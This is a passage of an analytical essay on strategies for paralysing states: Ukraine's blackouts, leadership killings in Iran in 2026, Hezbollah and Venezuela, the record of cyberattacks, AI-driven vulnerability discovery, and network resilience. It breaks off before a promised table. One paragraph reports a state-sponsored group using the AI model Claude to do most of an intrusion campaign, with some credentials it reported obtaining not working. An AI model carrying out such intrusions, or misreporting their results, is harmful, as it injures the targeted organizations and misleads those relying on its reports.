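### What the blackouts have done to the war effort

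Ukraine is an imperfect test of Warden's prediction that governments without electricity will usually make concessions, because it has never lost all its electricity and has so much at stake. After more than four years of war, its government still rations electricity, directs repairs and runs its own bombing campaign. Zelenskyy said in November 2026 that Ukrainian strikes had disabled more than half of Russia's oil refining capacity. Even if he exaggerated, Ukraine could not run such a campaign if the state were paralyzed.

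The attacks have still hurt Ukraine's war effort by disrupting industry and using up money, spare parts and skilled workers. RUSI's *Four Years On* reports that long-range strike campaigns have overstretched fighters and air defenses on both sides. A missile battery guarding a power station can't protect soldiers at the front. Oleksandr Danylyuk, who worked on both RUSI studies of the invasion, told ABC News that Russia's objective is now "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization". In the terms used for earlier wars, this combines attrition and punishment.

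Civilians have suffered much of the harm. In the summer of 2024, some cities had no power for 12 hours or more a day. Many apartment buildings lose heat and water when the electricity goes off. One woman told ABC News that old people's greatest fear is freezing to death.

If DiXi Group is right, repairs now lag months behind the damage, as the fourth premise requires. But the third premise has failed, because a country short of about an eighth of the electricity it needs can choose which uses to cut.

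## Killing a state's leaders while the state survives: Iran in 2026

Russia never reached Volodymyr Zelenskyy, but the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28, 2026, the first day of their war with Iran. Khamenei had held the final say in Iranian politics since 1989. More than nine months after his death, Iran still has a government and is still fighting.

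### The first day

General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the opening attack two days later at a Pentagon briefing, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). American cyber and space units went first, to stop Iran from seeing the attack or communicating about it. More than 100 aircraft and a salvo of cruise missiles followed at 9:45 a.m. Tehran time. The attack came in daylight because it depended on what Caine called a "trigger event", which Israeli forces carried out with help from American intelligence. Israeli aircraft killed Khamenei that day. The attackers also killed the defense minister, the chief of the armed forces' general staff and Mohammad Pakpour, who commanded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a separate military force that protects Iran's clerical rule.

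By Caine's count, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, over six times as many as the coalition had planned for the first day against Iraq in 1991. Israel hit hundreds more. The American total passed 11,000 within 30 days, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury*.

The early strikes concentrated on headquarters, missile sites, ships and intelligence facilities. Caine said they had left Iran unable to "see, coordinate, or respond effectively." But in the same briefing he reported that American and allied defenses had already intercepted hundreds of Iranian ballistic missiles, so the strikes had not paralyzed Iran's missile crews.

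Iran fired at Israel, at American bases and at energy facilities in the Gulf states. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which is 21 miles wide and normally carries around 20 percent of the world's crude oil and liquefied natural gas, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Iran at odds over talks as Hormuz standoff persists* (2026).

### What Iran learned from June 2025

Iran had already lost its top commanders once. On June 13, 2025, Israel began a twelve-day war with a surprise attack that killed the head of the Guards and the commander of their missile force. A later strike killed their intelligence chief, and the United States later joined the war by bombing three nuclear sites. Annahar's *Iran’s supreme leader’s inner circle mobilizes for war and leadership succession scenarios*, citing the New York Times, reports that the first strikes paralyzed the top of the military chain of command for the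 early hours of the war. Iran launched its first large missile barrage on the evening of June 13. By then replacements were taking over, and Iran kept firing until the ceasefire.

So Israel had achieved near-paralysis, but only for hours. Iran then had eight months to prepare for the next attack. According to Aaj News' *Khamenei appoints Ali Larijani as successor*, which cites the New York Times, Khamenei had four possible replacements named for every military and government post under his authority, and chose a small group of associates to make decisions if he was dead or out of contact. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post quotes a deputy defense minister as saying that Guards commanders had named successors three ranks down.

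These measures added to an older plan, which the Guards adopted in 2005 and call mosaic defense. Its main author was General Mohammad Jafari. USIP's *Iran's Military Doctrine* explains that the Guards reorganized into 31 commands, one for the city of Tehran and 30 for the provinces. They had studied American operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans and wanted a command system that would be hard to disable. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, describes each command as self-sustaining, with its own intelligence staff, supplies, and stocks of missiles and drones. Each commander is also allowed to act on general instructions issued in advance.

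The stockpiles matter as much as the permission, because a commander with full authority can't do much without missiles. Iran had built missile bases under mountains and put many of its launchers on trucks. American B-2 bombers flew 37-hour round trips to drop penetrating bombs on the underground sites, but mobile launchers and small drones are much harder to find.

On March 1 the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that Iran's military units were "now independent and somehow isolated" and were following instructions given to them earlier, like Halvia's sealed order but on a national scale. This arrangement probably explains part of the difference between the two wars, but Iran also had more warning in 2026. The United States had spent the previous month moving ships and aircraft into the region, so Iranian crews would have been on alert under any system of command.

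### The price of delegation

Dispersed command has drawbacks. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* quotes Colin Clarke, director of the Soufan Center, a New York think tank. He expected scattered units to be harder to destroy but less effective, because they could not concentrate their fire. Such units might also hit the wrong country. Turkey, a NATO member, said it intercepted an Iranian missile on March 4, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of a drone attack the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both. Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guards at the advocacy group United Against Nuclear Iran, thought the increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets in the Gulf might mean that command was breaking down. They might equally have been a deliberate attempt to make the war damaging for everyone.

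Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) raised a more serious worry, that killing the supreme leader would leave a military acting on authority granted in advance, with nobody able to call it off. But in June someone in Tehran could evidently still order the shooting to stop and get most units to obey. Iran and the United States announced a preliminary deal to end the war (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*, 2026), and within days tankers were sailing through the Strait of Hormuz again (The Straits Times, *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain*, 2026). The truce collapsed in July after new attacks on tankers, and it is hard to tell from outside whether Tehran ordered all of them.

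### Was Khamenei irreplaceable?

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argues in Just Security that decapitation works only if the leader is irreplaceable, a view in line with US Air Force doctrine. Killing a leader may bring down an organization if authority belongs to that one person, but if authority is spread across institutions, a successor takes over.

On paper, Ali Khamenei held authority in Iran, commanding the armed forces and directly overseeing the Guards. But his son Mojtaba replaced him as supreme leader about a week after his death, and Mojtaba's absence since then is strong evidence that the office was less vital than it looked. He has not appeared in public since the war began, and *Unseen for nine months* (Stephen, 2026) reports that no new photograph or recording of him has come out either. In December, after nine months of wartime diplomacy, Foreign Minister Araghchi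 admitted that he had never met Mojtaba, though he insisted that the new leader was in full control (Israel National News, *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei*, 2026).

A group of officers, clerics and politicians has made the decisions instead, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026). The group survived further losses, including the death of Ali Larijani, the adviser Khamenei had trusted to hold the government together in an emergency, in a later strike. Ahmad Vahidi ran the Guards from the start of the war, but Iran did not formally confirm him as commander until August, when it filled six of its top security posts within 48 hours. *Iran’s New War Cabinet Is Really an Old One* (Vatanka, 2026) shows that several of the appointees already had the jobs in practice or had held them before.

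The system has still suffered. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, describe Iranians guessing at their leader's plans after he failed to send even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. But a government can still run a war when its own people don't know what its leader is planning.

Evidence that Iran's leaders could be replaced was available before the attack, which reduces the risk of circular reasoning in calling them replaceable after someone has replaced them. The Guards had announced their doctrine 21 years earlier, they had their own intelligence service and business empire, and newspapers had already described Khamenei's succession plans.

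### Two blockades

About six weeks of intense bombing failed to reopen the strait, and the United States began blockading Iran's oil exports. It lifted the blockade under the June deal but reimposed it after the truce failed and Iran closed the strait again. Since then the two sides have alternated between talks and limited strikes. In mid-November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that more than 20 US Navy ships were enforcing the blockade and that the fighting had not returned to its early intensity.

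The strait was still dangerous in early December. By December 3 the blockade had turned back or redirected 163 commercial ships, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Two days later the Guards announced that explosions had hit five tankers using routes Iran had not authorized. Nicastro (2026), in *Iran War Day 282*, reports opposite assessments from that same day by two officials who both had obvious reasons to sound confident. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran would have no oil income left by the end of the month. Araghchi said the United States had "achieved none of its targets" and that Iran was ready either to negotiate or to keep fighting.

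### What went wrong, if anything did

Schmitt thinks the opening attack did outpace Iran's decisions, as Boyd would have wanted. But the United States had no follow-on operation ready, he says, so the benefit of moving first soon disappeared. Later the campaign became a series of strikes and pauses, and each pause gave Iran time to recover. Schmitt also argues that killing Khamenei at the start used up the attackers' greatest threat before bargaining began. The survivors learned from it that the regime itself was at stake, which gave them a reason to endure almost anything.

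The first of these criticisms is partly right, but it may overstate how much there was to exploit. Iranian crews fired back within hours, so any paralysis was confined to the top of the government. Using that paralysis to overthrow the government would have required a ground war, and the occupation of Iraq had shown what could follow. A smaller operation to hold the coast along the strait might have been more useful, though the troops would have been within easy range of Iranian drones.

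Maximilian Bremer, a retired US Air Force colonel, and Kelly Grieco, of the Stimson Center, offer an explanation that hardly involves Iran's leaders. In Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), they argue that the United States won an air war of destruction above 20,000 feet, where it could bomb almost as it liked, while Iran won an air war of disruption near the surface. Iran used drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars each to make shipping too dangerous and too expensive to insure. A drone launched from the Iranian coast can reach a tanker in minutes, so American forces would have had to stay close to the strait to stop it. Iranian attacks had pushed their carriers and stealth fighters back to the Arabian Sea, Jordan and Israel.

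This explains the failure in the strait better than Schmitt's account does. A crew with a truckload of drones and a standing order to attack ships needs little from a general staff. Iran does not have to hit many ships, because shipowners and insurers stay away as long as attacks remain possible.

Bremer and Grieco probably decided too quickly who would win the test of endurance that followed. Writing in early summer, they expected rising fuel prices and worried allies to force Washington to give up first. Six months later, Washington was still enforcing a blockade. But Iran was still fighting too, and ships could not safely use a strait that had been open before the war.

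David Deptula, who helped plan the 1991 bombing of Iraq, sees the campaign as sound strategy. The best argument for his view is that the campaign achieved much of what it officially set out to do. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, said at the March 2 briefing that this was "not a so-called regime-change war" and listed the targets as Iran's missiles, missile factories, navy and nuclear program. Critics of the campaign accept that it sank much of the navy and damaged the missile force. The nuclear result is less certain because inspectors have not been able to verify where Iran's enriched uranium is.

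The defense is weaker if the aims also included overthrowing the government. Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu both called on Iranians to take over after the bombing. Even if the aims were narrower, Iran's closing of the strait was foreseeable. According to Schmitt, American military leaders anticipated it, but politicians rejected their warning.

M.L.R. Smith points out that much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a regime. The attackers changed Iran's regime on the first day if the word means the people at the top, and Hegseth said as much, but not if it means the institutions and interests that keep those people in power. Smith also allows that regime change could mean the same order surviving but becoming more compliant. He thinks air power can help bring down a government when someone on the ground is ready to replace it, as the Northern Alliance was in Afghanistan in 2001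 and the rebels were in Libya in 2011. Iran had many angry citizens but no organized opposition able to seize power, and its security forces had bloodily suppressed nationwide protests only weeks before the war. Smith does not rule out a later collapse, since governments can look stable until shortly before they fall.

### Hezbollah and Venezuela

Israel's attack on Hezbollah in 2024 came much closer to paralysis. On September 17 and 18, thousands of pagers and hundreds of walkie-talkies that Israel had secretly filled with explosives blew up across Lebanon, killing about 40 people, including children, and injuring more than 3,000. Hezbollah had been using pagers because it thought phones were unsafe, and now it couldn't trust pagers either. On September 27 Israel bombed and killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led Hezbollah since 1992, and within another week it had killed his likely successor.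 Israel also bombed Hezbollah's rocket stocks and sent troops into southern Lebanon. In late November Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire without the truce in Gaza that it had long demanded. But that same week it had still been able to fire about 250 rockets and other weapons at Israel in one day. Hezbollah then set up a layered command system of its own, according to Caspian Post's *Iran Builds War-Time Leadership Structure*, and it was fighting Israel again in 2026.

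In Venezuela the United States removed a president and left his government in place. On January 3, 2026, American forces raided Caracas, captured Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with the army, the ministries and the ruling party largely intact. Trump warned that she could fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate. She complied, most importantly by opening the country's oil industry to American companies. Trump still cites this as a model, and wrote in December that the United States had won in Venezuela "in one day".

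The raid succeeded because Maduro was replaceable. Washington needed a successor who could accept its terms and have her orders obeyed, and a paralyzed Venezuelan government could not have delivered the oil. Schmitt's condition therefore applies when the attacker wants the enemy to stop functioning. An attacker who wants concessions needs a leader who can be replaced by someone with enough authority to make them. In Pape's terms, the raid was successful coercion.

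Iran had successors with that authority, as the June deal showed, but they had less reason to give way than Rodríguez did. She could expect to stay in office if she complied. Iran's new leaders had heard Trump demand unconditional surrender and call for their overthrow, and Israel was still killing their colleagues. Unlike Venezuela, they could also hurt the United States by closing the strait.

Hezbollah differed from Iran in other ways too. Israel killed its leaders and disabled much of its middle ranks within a few weeks, faster than Hezbollah could replace them, and the Israeli army was just across the border. Iran had about 150,000 Guards spread over a country roughly 160 times the size of Lebanon, and no ground invasion followed the bombing. Iran had also been through a smaller version of the same attack eight months earlier.

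Killing several layers of leaders can also change who is left to negotiate. Trump said in June that the war had removed a first and second "set" of Iranian leaders, and that the third was "very rational". But in *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War judged the commanders promoted in August to be at least as aggressive and uncompromising as the men they replaced.

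## Paralysis by cyberattack: predictions and record

American cyber units helped open the attack on Iran in 2026, but bombs and missiles did most of the damage. Since the 1990s some theorists have expected cyberattacks to disable an army or even a whole country with little physical force.

### From blitzkrieg to a "cyber Pearl Harbor"

John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, researchers at the American think tank RAND, made "cyberwar" a military term. *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1993) said that it "may be to the twenty first century what blitzkrieg was to the twentieth". In their sense, an army wages cyberwar when it uses hacking or any other means to disrupt whatever the enemy relies on to know where its own forces are, what they can do and which threats to face first. They compared this to a chess game in which one player sees the whole board and the other sees only his own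 pieces. Their main example was the Mongols of the thirteenth century, whose mounted messengers kept distant commanders in daily contact.

This is close to Boyd's idea of disorientation, and it also requires someone to exploit the enemy's confusion. Arquilla and Ronfeldt imagined small, mobile forces doing so to make the enemy surrender, and did not predict that hackers could win a war alone.

Other writers soon applied the idea to whole countries. In 1995 RAND ran exercises for the US Defense Department in which officials had to respond to failures of telephones, trains and banks during an imagined crisis in the Persian Gulf. Like bombing in earlier theories, cyberattacks in such scenarios were a way to strike a society without first defeating its army.

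Leon Panetta, then the US defense secretary, gave the best-known warning in a speech to business executives, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012). He said that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate cities' water or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. In the worst case, they would do several of these things at once and disable military communications, in combination with a physical attack. He called this a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would "paralyze and shock the nation". This is essentially Warden's parallel attack, with hackers doing much of what aircraft would do.

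Panetta had some evidence for his warning. Two months earlier, malicious software had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and he said intruders had already entered the control systems of some American infrastructure. He was also urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, which gave him a reason to emphasize the worst case. Pearl Harbor is a poor example of paralysis, since the United States went on to fight and win the war.

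### What the attacks did

Most of the best evidence comes from Ukraine. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer studied five Russian cyber operations there between 2014 and 2017, using technical reports and interviews with Ukrainian specialists. The table includes three of these operations, along with two later attacks and one accident.

| Event | What stopped working | For how long |
|---|---|---|
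| Power cut in western Ukraine, December 2015 | Electricity for 230,000 people | 6 hours |
| Power cut in Kyiv, December 2016 | About 200 megawatts of supply | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | An estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine, and more in other countries | Days to weeks, with much of the data lost for good |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe | Days to weeks |
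| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Phone service for some 24 million customers | About 1 to 8 days |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, July 2024 | About 8.5 million computers worldwide | Hours to about 10 days |

The power cuts are the nearest thing to Panetta's scenario, and both were small. The first deprived Ukraine of about 0.015 percent of a day's electricity. Engineers restored the supply both times by switching to manual control. In 2016 the hackers had hoped to do lasting damage to equipment, but they made a basic error. That blackout came around midnight, when most businesses were closed. In the winter of 2025–26, missiles and drones knocked out about 35 times as much of Ukraine's generating capacity as the hackers had cut off in Kyiv.

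NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data, did far more economic harm. Maschmeyer puts the cost at about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's gross domestic product in 2017. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. Its chairman later said that staff worked by hand in the meantime and that volume fell by only about 20 percent. The program also infected Russia's state oil company, and the United States imposed sanctions on Russia. Russia had been trying to stop Ukraine's move toward the European Union, but Ukraine did not abandon it.

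The military purpose of the attack on the satellite company Viasat was clearer, because the attack began about an hour before the 2022 invasion. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says it plausibly weakened communications at the front, though this is unconfirmed. He judges that Russian cyberattacks did negligible damage after the opening phase of the war. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a huge loss in communications but later explained that satellite links had been a backup to land lines. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, but they kept generating power.

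Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, suffered perhaps the most serious of these attacks. Hackers wiped thousands of its servers, air raid sirens failed in some places, and some shops couldn't take card payments. People lined up to buy SIM cards from other companies. The attack hit a vital point of the company but did not paralyze the country. Ukraine's security service said the army was largely unaffected because it did not depend on civilian operators.

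### An accidental test

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Airlines canceled more than 5,000 flights that day, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centers in several American states had trouble answering calls. Delta Air Lines needed about five days to recover and canceled some 7,000 flights. One estimate put the losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. About 99 percent of the affected systems were working again within ten days.

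The accident struck many kinds of organization in many countries at nearly the same time, as Warden wanted an attack to do. Yet governments kept functioning, and most hospitals used pen and paper and kept treating patients. By Microsoft's count, the crash affected fewer than 1 percent of Windows computers, so nearly everyone who had to deal with it still had working equipment nearby.

A deliberate attack could be much worse. CrowdStrike quickly identified its mistake and helped its customers fix it, whereas an attacker could have erased their data, damaged their backups and struck again during the repairs. The accident also left electricity and telephones working, which the technicians needed. The outage is good evidence that a society can recover from losing many computers at once, but poor evidence about what would happen if power and communications failed too.

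### Why the effects have been modest

The political scientist Thomas Rid was an early skeptic, describing virtual conflict in *Think Again* (2012) as "still more hype than reality". He argued that an act of war must be potentially violent, serve a political purpose and be a means of forcing the enemy to do something, and that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. He classed the known cases as sabotage, spying or subversion. That may be right as a matter of definition, but it doesn't settle whether cyberattacks can paralyze a country, because an attacker can disable something without violence.

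Erik Gartzke's 2013 objection applies more directly. He argued that harm done over the internet is usually temporary, so it shifts the balance of power only if the attacker follows up before the victim recovers, probably with military force. This requirement is the fifth premise of the paralysis argument. A cyberattack might be useful to a country that could already invade, but a six-hour blackout would achieve little without that ability.

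In *Invisible Digital Front* (2017), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in eastern Ukraine, and then in Syria, and found that cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting in either war. Hackers struggled even to respond to events at the front. Many of the attacks were fairly crude, such as knocking websites offline, so the study is weaker evidence of what a capable state could do with its best attacks. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly* (2022) describes targets that would be more useful to an army, including enemy radars and command systems.

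### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer attributes the poor results to the need for secrecy. A bomber can keep attacking after the enemy has seen it, but a hacker works through the victim's own computers, and a victim who notices can remove the intruder and repair the flaw. He argues that this forces attackers to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation has an effect, measured from the start of preparation. Intensity is how badly it hurts each target and how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's command of the victim's system and of what the attack does to it.

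Suppose Halvia's neighbor wants its hackers to shut down all 60 of Halvia's essential sites on the same night. Preparation takes 12 months, and at each site Halvia has a 1 percent chance of discovering the intruders in any month. If the neighbor targets only one site, its chance of staying hidden is 89 percent. If it targets all 60, the chance that Halvia discovers nothing is less than one in a thousand, and a single discovery could lead Halvia's engineers to search every site. The neighbor could prepare faster, but its hackers would know less about the systems and make more mistakes.

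The Russian operations fit this pattern fairly well. The 2015 power cut took 19 months to prepare. The hackers spent 31 months on the more ambitious attack of 2016, and it failed to do the damage they intended. NotPetya took only six months and reached an enormous number of computers, but it spread out of control. The same group spent 12 months on its next operation, BadRabbit, and limited how the program spread. BadRabbit reached about 200 targets and had no measurable strategic effect.

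Some analysts think Russia was only testing its tools. Maschmeyer replies that a test wouldn't justify spending years on an attack that shows future victims what to repair. He adds that the hackers didn't overcome the trade-off despite their practice.

Five operations by one country can't establish a general law. Maschmeyer's measure of control also includes how quickly the victim undid the damage, so hackers appear to have had less control when a power company had good manual switches. Discovery doesn't always stop an attack. The companies hit in 2015 had found signs of the intrusion months earlier but failed to act. Loss of control also matters less to an attacker who doesn't care about harming bystanders.

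Jason Healey, a cybersecurity scholar, argued in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that Maschmeyer's conclusion overlooked several important factors. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that all such operations rely on secretly exploiting flaws, and that they tend to work less well the more urgent and important the attacker's goal is. If so, paralyzing a country is about the worst use for them, because it requires intense effects on many targets at a chosen time.

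### Attacks held in reserve

The public record may leave out the best cyberweapons. In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, Libicki (2009) observed that cyberattacks "deplete themselves quickly", because victims learn from them and fix the flaws. A state with access to an enemy's power grid therefore has good reason to save that access for a major war.

The strongest evidence for this is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers working for the Chinese state. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies found little sign of ordinary spying and concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war with the United States. China denies responsibility.

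Volt Typhoon is a serious problem for Maschmeyer's argument because it shows that hackers can stay hidden in many important systems for years. Even Maschmeyer allows that cyberattacks could be worth the effort and risk between nuclear powers that expect to fight each other, such as the United States and China. But access alone doesn't show how much damage the hackers could have done or how long it would have lasted, and they lost some of that access when the Americans found them.

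If China invaded Taiwan, a week of confusion at American ports, railways and bases in the Pacific might delay reinforcements long enough to matter, so China might not need to paralyze the whole United States. This plan is more plausible than Panetta's scenario because the stoppage would be local and the Chinese military would be ready to use it.

Russia had strong reasons to use its best cyberattacks when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the most effective one known was the attack on Viasat's satellite network. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against states having much stronger attacks in reserve, because Russia expected a quick victory and wanted Ukraine's infrastructure intact.

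### What AI changes

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. In October 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70 percent of websites whose server language is known. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade and could have let attackers take over a website's server. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before any attacker did.

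ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) describes governments and companies working through the night to install the patches, which briefly took dozens of websites offline. Security specialists called that month's run of attacks and leaks "Black October", but Scribner reports that many organizations had so far avoided massive real-world harm.

The number of patches has grown sharply. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a count cited in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Researchers and companies have disclosed about 100,000 software flaws in 2026, but attackers are known to have used only 1,363 of them. Defenders could therefore focus on a small fraction of flaws if they knew in advance which ones attackers would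 use.

AI can also carry out much of an intrusion. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude against about 30 organizations, and that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers succeeded in only a few cases, and some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining didn't work. A year later, Google reported that attackers had moved on to more sophisticated uses of AI, including studying patches to find the flaws they fix. Attackers can then use those flaws to break into systems that haven't been patched.

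Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who now works for a venture capital firm, calls it a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. Both may be right, because finding a flaw first helps defenders only if someone can repair it without breaking anything else.

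That has become harder to do safely. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a series of failures in November. Microsoft's email and office services went down, a network fault stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase and Apple had outages too. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by cyberattacks. But Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to patching after the PHP alert, when some systems did not restart as expected.

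Only the NSA's outage has such a direct official explanation. Microsoft traced its failure to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause. Still, the security specialists quoted in The Straits Times consider hurried patching a likely factor in the wider run of outages, because emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing. Defenders can now disrupt their own services while guarding against attacks that no one has carried out.

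AI improves speed more than the other two things in Maschmeyer's trade-off. It also helps attackers work on many targets at once without training hundreds of skilled hackers. If AI cut the neighbor's preparation from 12 months to one, its chance of staying hidden at all 60 Halvian sites would rise from less than one in a thousand to about 55 percent. If Halvia also used AI and raised its monthly chance of discovery at each site from 1 to 5 percent, the neighbor's chance would fall to about 5 percent.

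AI probably helps attackers less with control. Maschmeyer suggested in 2021 that it could help them map networks and direct large operations, and it may well do so. But people in Ukraine helped limit the damage by working around the disabled systems. Engineers operated switches by hand, and customers bought SIM cards from another company. An attacker who rehearses on a copy of a network can't test how the people who depend on it will respond.

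More speed could still make paralysis last longer. If AI kept finding new flaws, an attacker could strike again whenever the victim began to recover, as Allied bombers did at the Leuna fuel plant. None of the attackers in Ukraine managed this against a computer network. An attacker with AI would have a better chance against a country that repairs its systems slowly, and the outages of November 2026 suggest that even well-funded organizations have trouble making repairs quickly and safely.

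## Why decentralized and adaptive targets are hard to paralyze

How much damage a network can take depends on how its parts connect and how fast people repair them. Engineers and physicists have studied both since the 1960s, and their findings are more precise than those of most military theorists.

### Baran's three networks

Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, wanted to design a communications system that several hundred military stations could still use after a nuclear attack. His *On Distributed Communications* (1964) compared three designs.

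In a centralized network, every station connects to one hub. Halvia's military telephone system is centralized because all eight brigades reach the general staff through one exchange. A decentralized network joins several hubs, so an attacker has to destroy a few points instead of one. In a distributed network, each station connects to its neighbors, like the knots in a fishing net, and there are no hubs to destroy.

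Baran simulated attacks on a distributed network of 324 stations. He counted a station as surviving only if it was intact and could still reach the largest group of intact stations, because he assumed small isolated groups would be useless. Connecting all the stations with no spare routes takes about one link per station. Baran found that with about three times as many links, the network could withstand extremely heavy attacks and lose almost no stations beyond those destroyed. More links than that added little.

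This result depended on each station finding new routes after the attack. Baran also tested a network in which every pair of stations had three separate routes chosen in advance. It did much worse, even when stations and links were only slightly unreliable, because a long route fails if any station along it fails. Spare links therefore help far more in a network that can adapt. In Baran's design, each station used recent traffic to determine which routes were working, and no central office directed the messages.

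An attacker could instead try to cut the network in two. Baran calculated that a 90 percent chance of cutting a line of 32 links would take 288 weapons, if each had a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. Even then, almost half of the original stations could work together if they had a hidden alternative command.

### The breaking point

Baran noticed that his networks withstood more and more damage up to a certain point and then deteriorated rapidly. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived a formula for this point when a network loses nodes at random. It falls apart once the share of nodes lost reaches

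1 − 1/(k − 1)

where k is the mean of the squared number of links per node, divided by the mean number of links.

The formula comes from considering what happens when you follow a link to the node at its end. If nodes reached this way have at least one other link on average, you can usually keep going, and a large part of the network is connected. Otherwise, you soon reach a dead end. The formula squares the number of links because a node with more links is at the end of more of them, so you are more likely to reach it.

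In a network where every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link and each node has four links on average, the mean of the squared number of links per node is 20, so k is 20 divided by 4, or 5. The network breaks into small scattered groups when it has lost 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent, of its nodes. The remaining quarter are undamaged, but they can communicate only within their own groups.

Halvia's telephone exchange and eight brigades form a network of nine nodes. The exchange has eight links and each brigade has one, so k is 4.5 and the formula gives a breaking point of 71 percent. Yet a single bomb on the exchange disconnects every brigade. The formula fails here because it assumes random wiring and random losses, while all of Halvia's links run through the exchange and its neighbor chooses what to bomb.

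### Choosing the best-connected nodes

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) examined what happens when an attacker removes a network's best-connected nodes first. One example was a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each a separately managed network such as an Internet provider's. Removing 2.5 percent of the nodes at random did not lengthen the average route between the others. Removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it, and removing about 3 percent this way, or fewer than 200 nodes, broke the map apart. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the Internet would have to lose more than 99 percent of its nodes at random before it broke apart.

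The difference arises because most of these nodes have only one or two links, while a few have a great many, so random failures mostly hit nodes that hardly matter. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review by Albert and Barabási, concludes that such networks survive random damage better than evenly connected ones but break down sooner under targeted attack.

This is good evidence for the first premise of the paralysis argument, that the enemy depends on a few vital points. A network can have vital points even if nobody designed it around a center. Cohen, Erez and colleagues found in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* that the attack may also do serious harm before the network breaks apart.

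But disabling a real node is much harder than deleting one in a simulation. Each of those 200 nodes could be a company with many buildings and thousands of miles of cable, and an attacker would have to disable all of it. The simulation also leaves out repairs and new connections between the surviving nodes. An attacker would need an accurate map of the network too, and even that would help little if all the nodes had about the same number of links. Albert and colleagues found that removing the best-connected nodes from such a network lengthened routes about as much as removing nodes at random.

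### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations rely on communication networks for control, and those networks need electricity to run. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each node depends on one node in the other. A node stops working if its partner fails or if it loses contact with the main part of its own network.

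Failures then spread in rounds. Suppose a Halvian power station goes down and the telephone exchange that relied on it stops working. Two smaller exchanges could reach the main telephone network only through that one, so they stop working too. The power stations that these two exchanges helped control fail next, which may cut off other stations.

The table gives the share of the original nodes that can still work together when nodes have four links on average. The last column comes from the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues.
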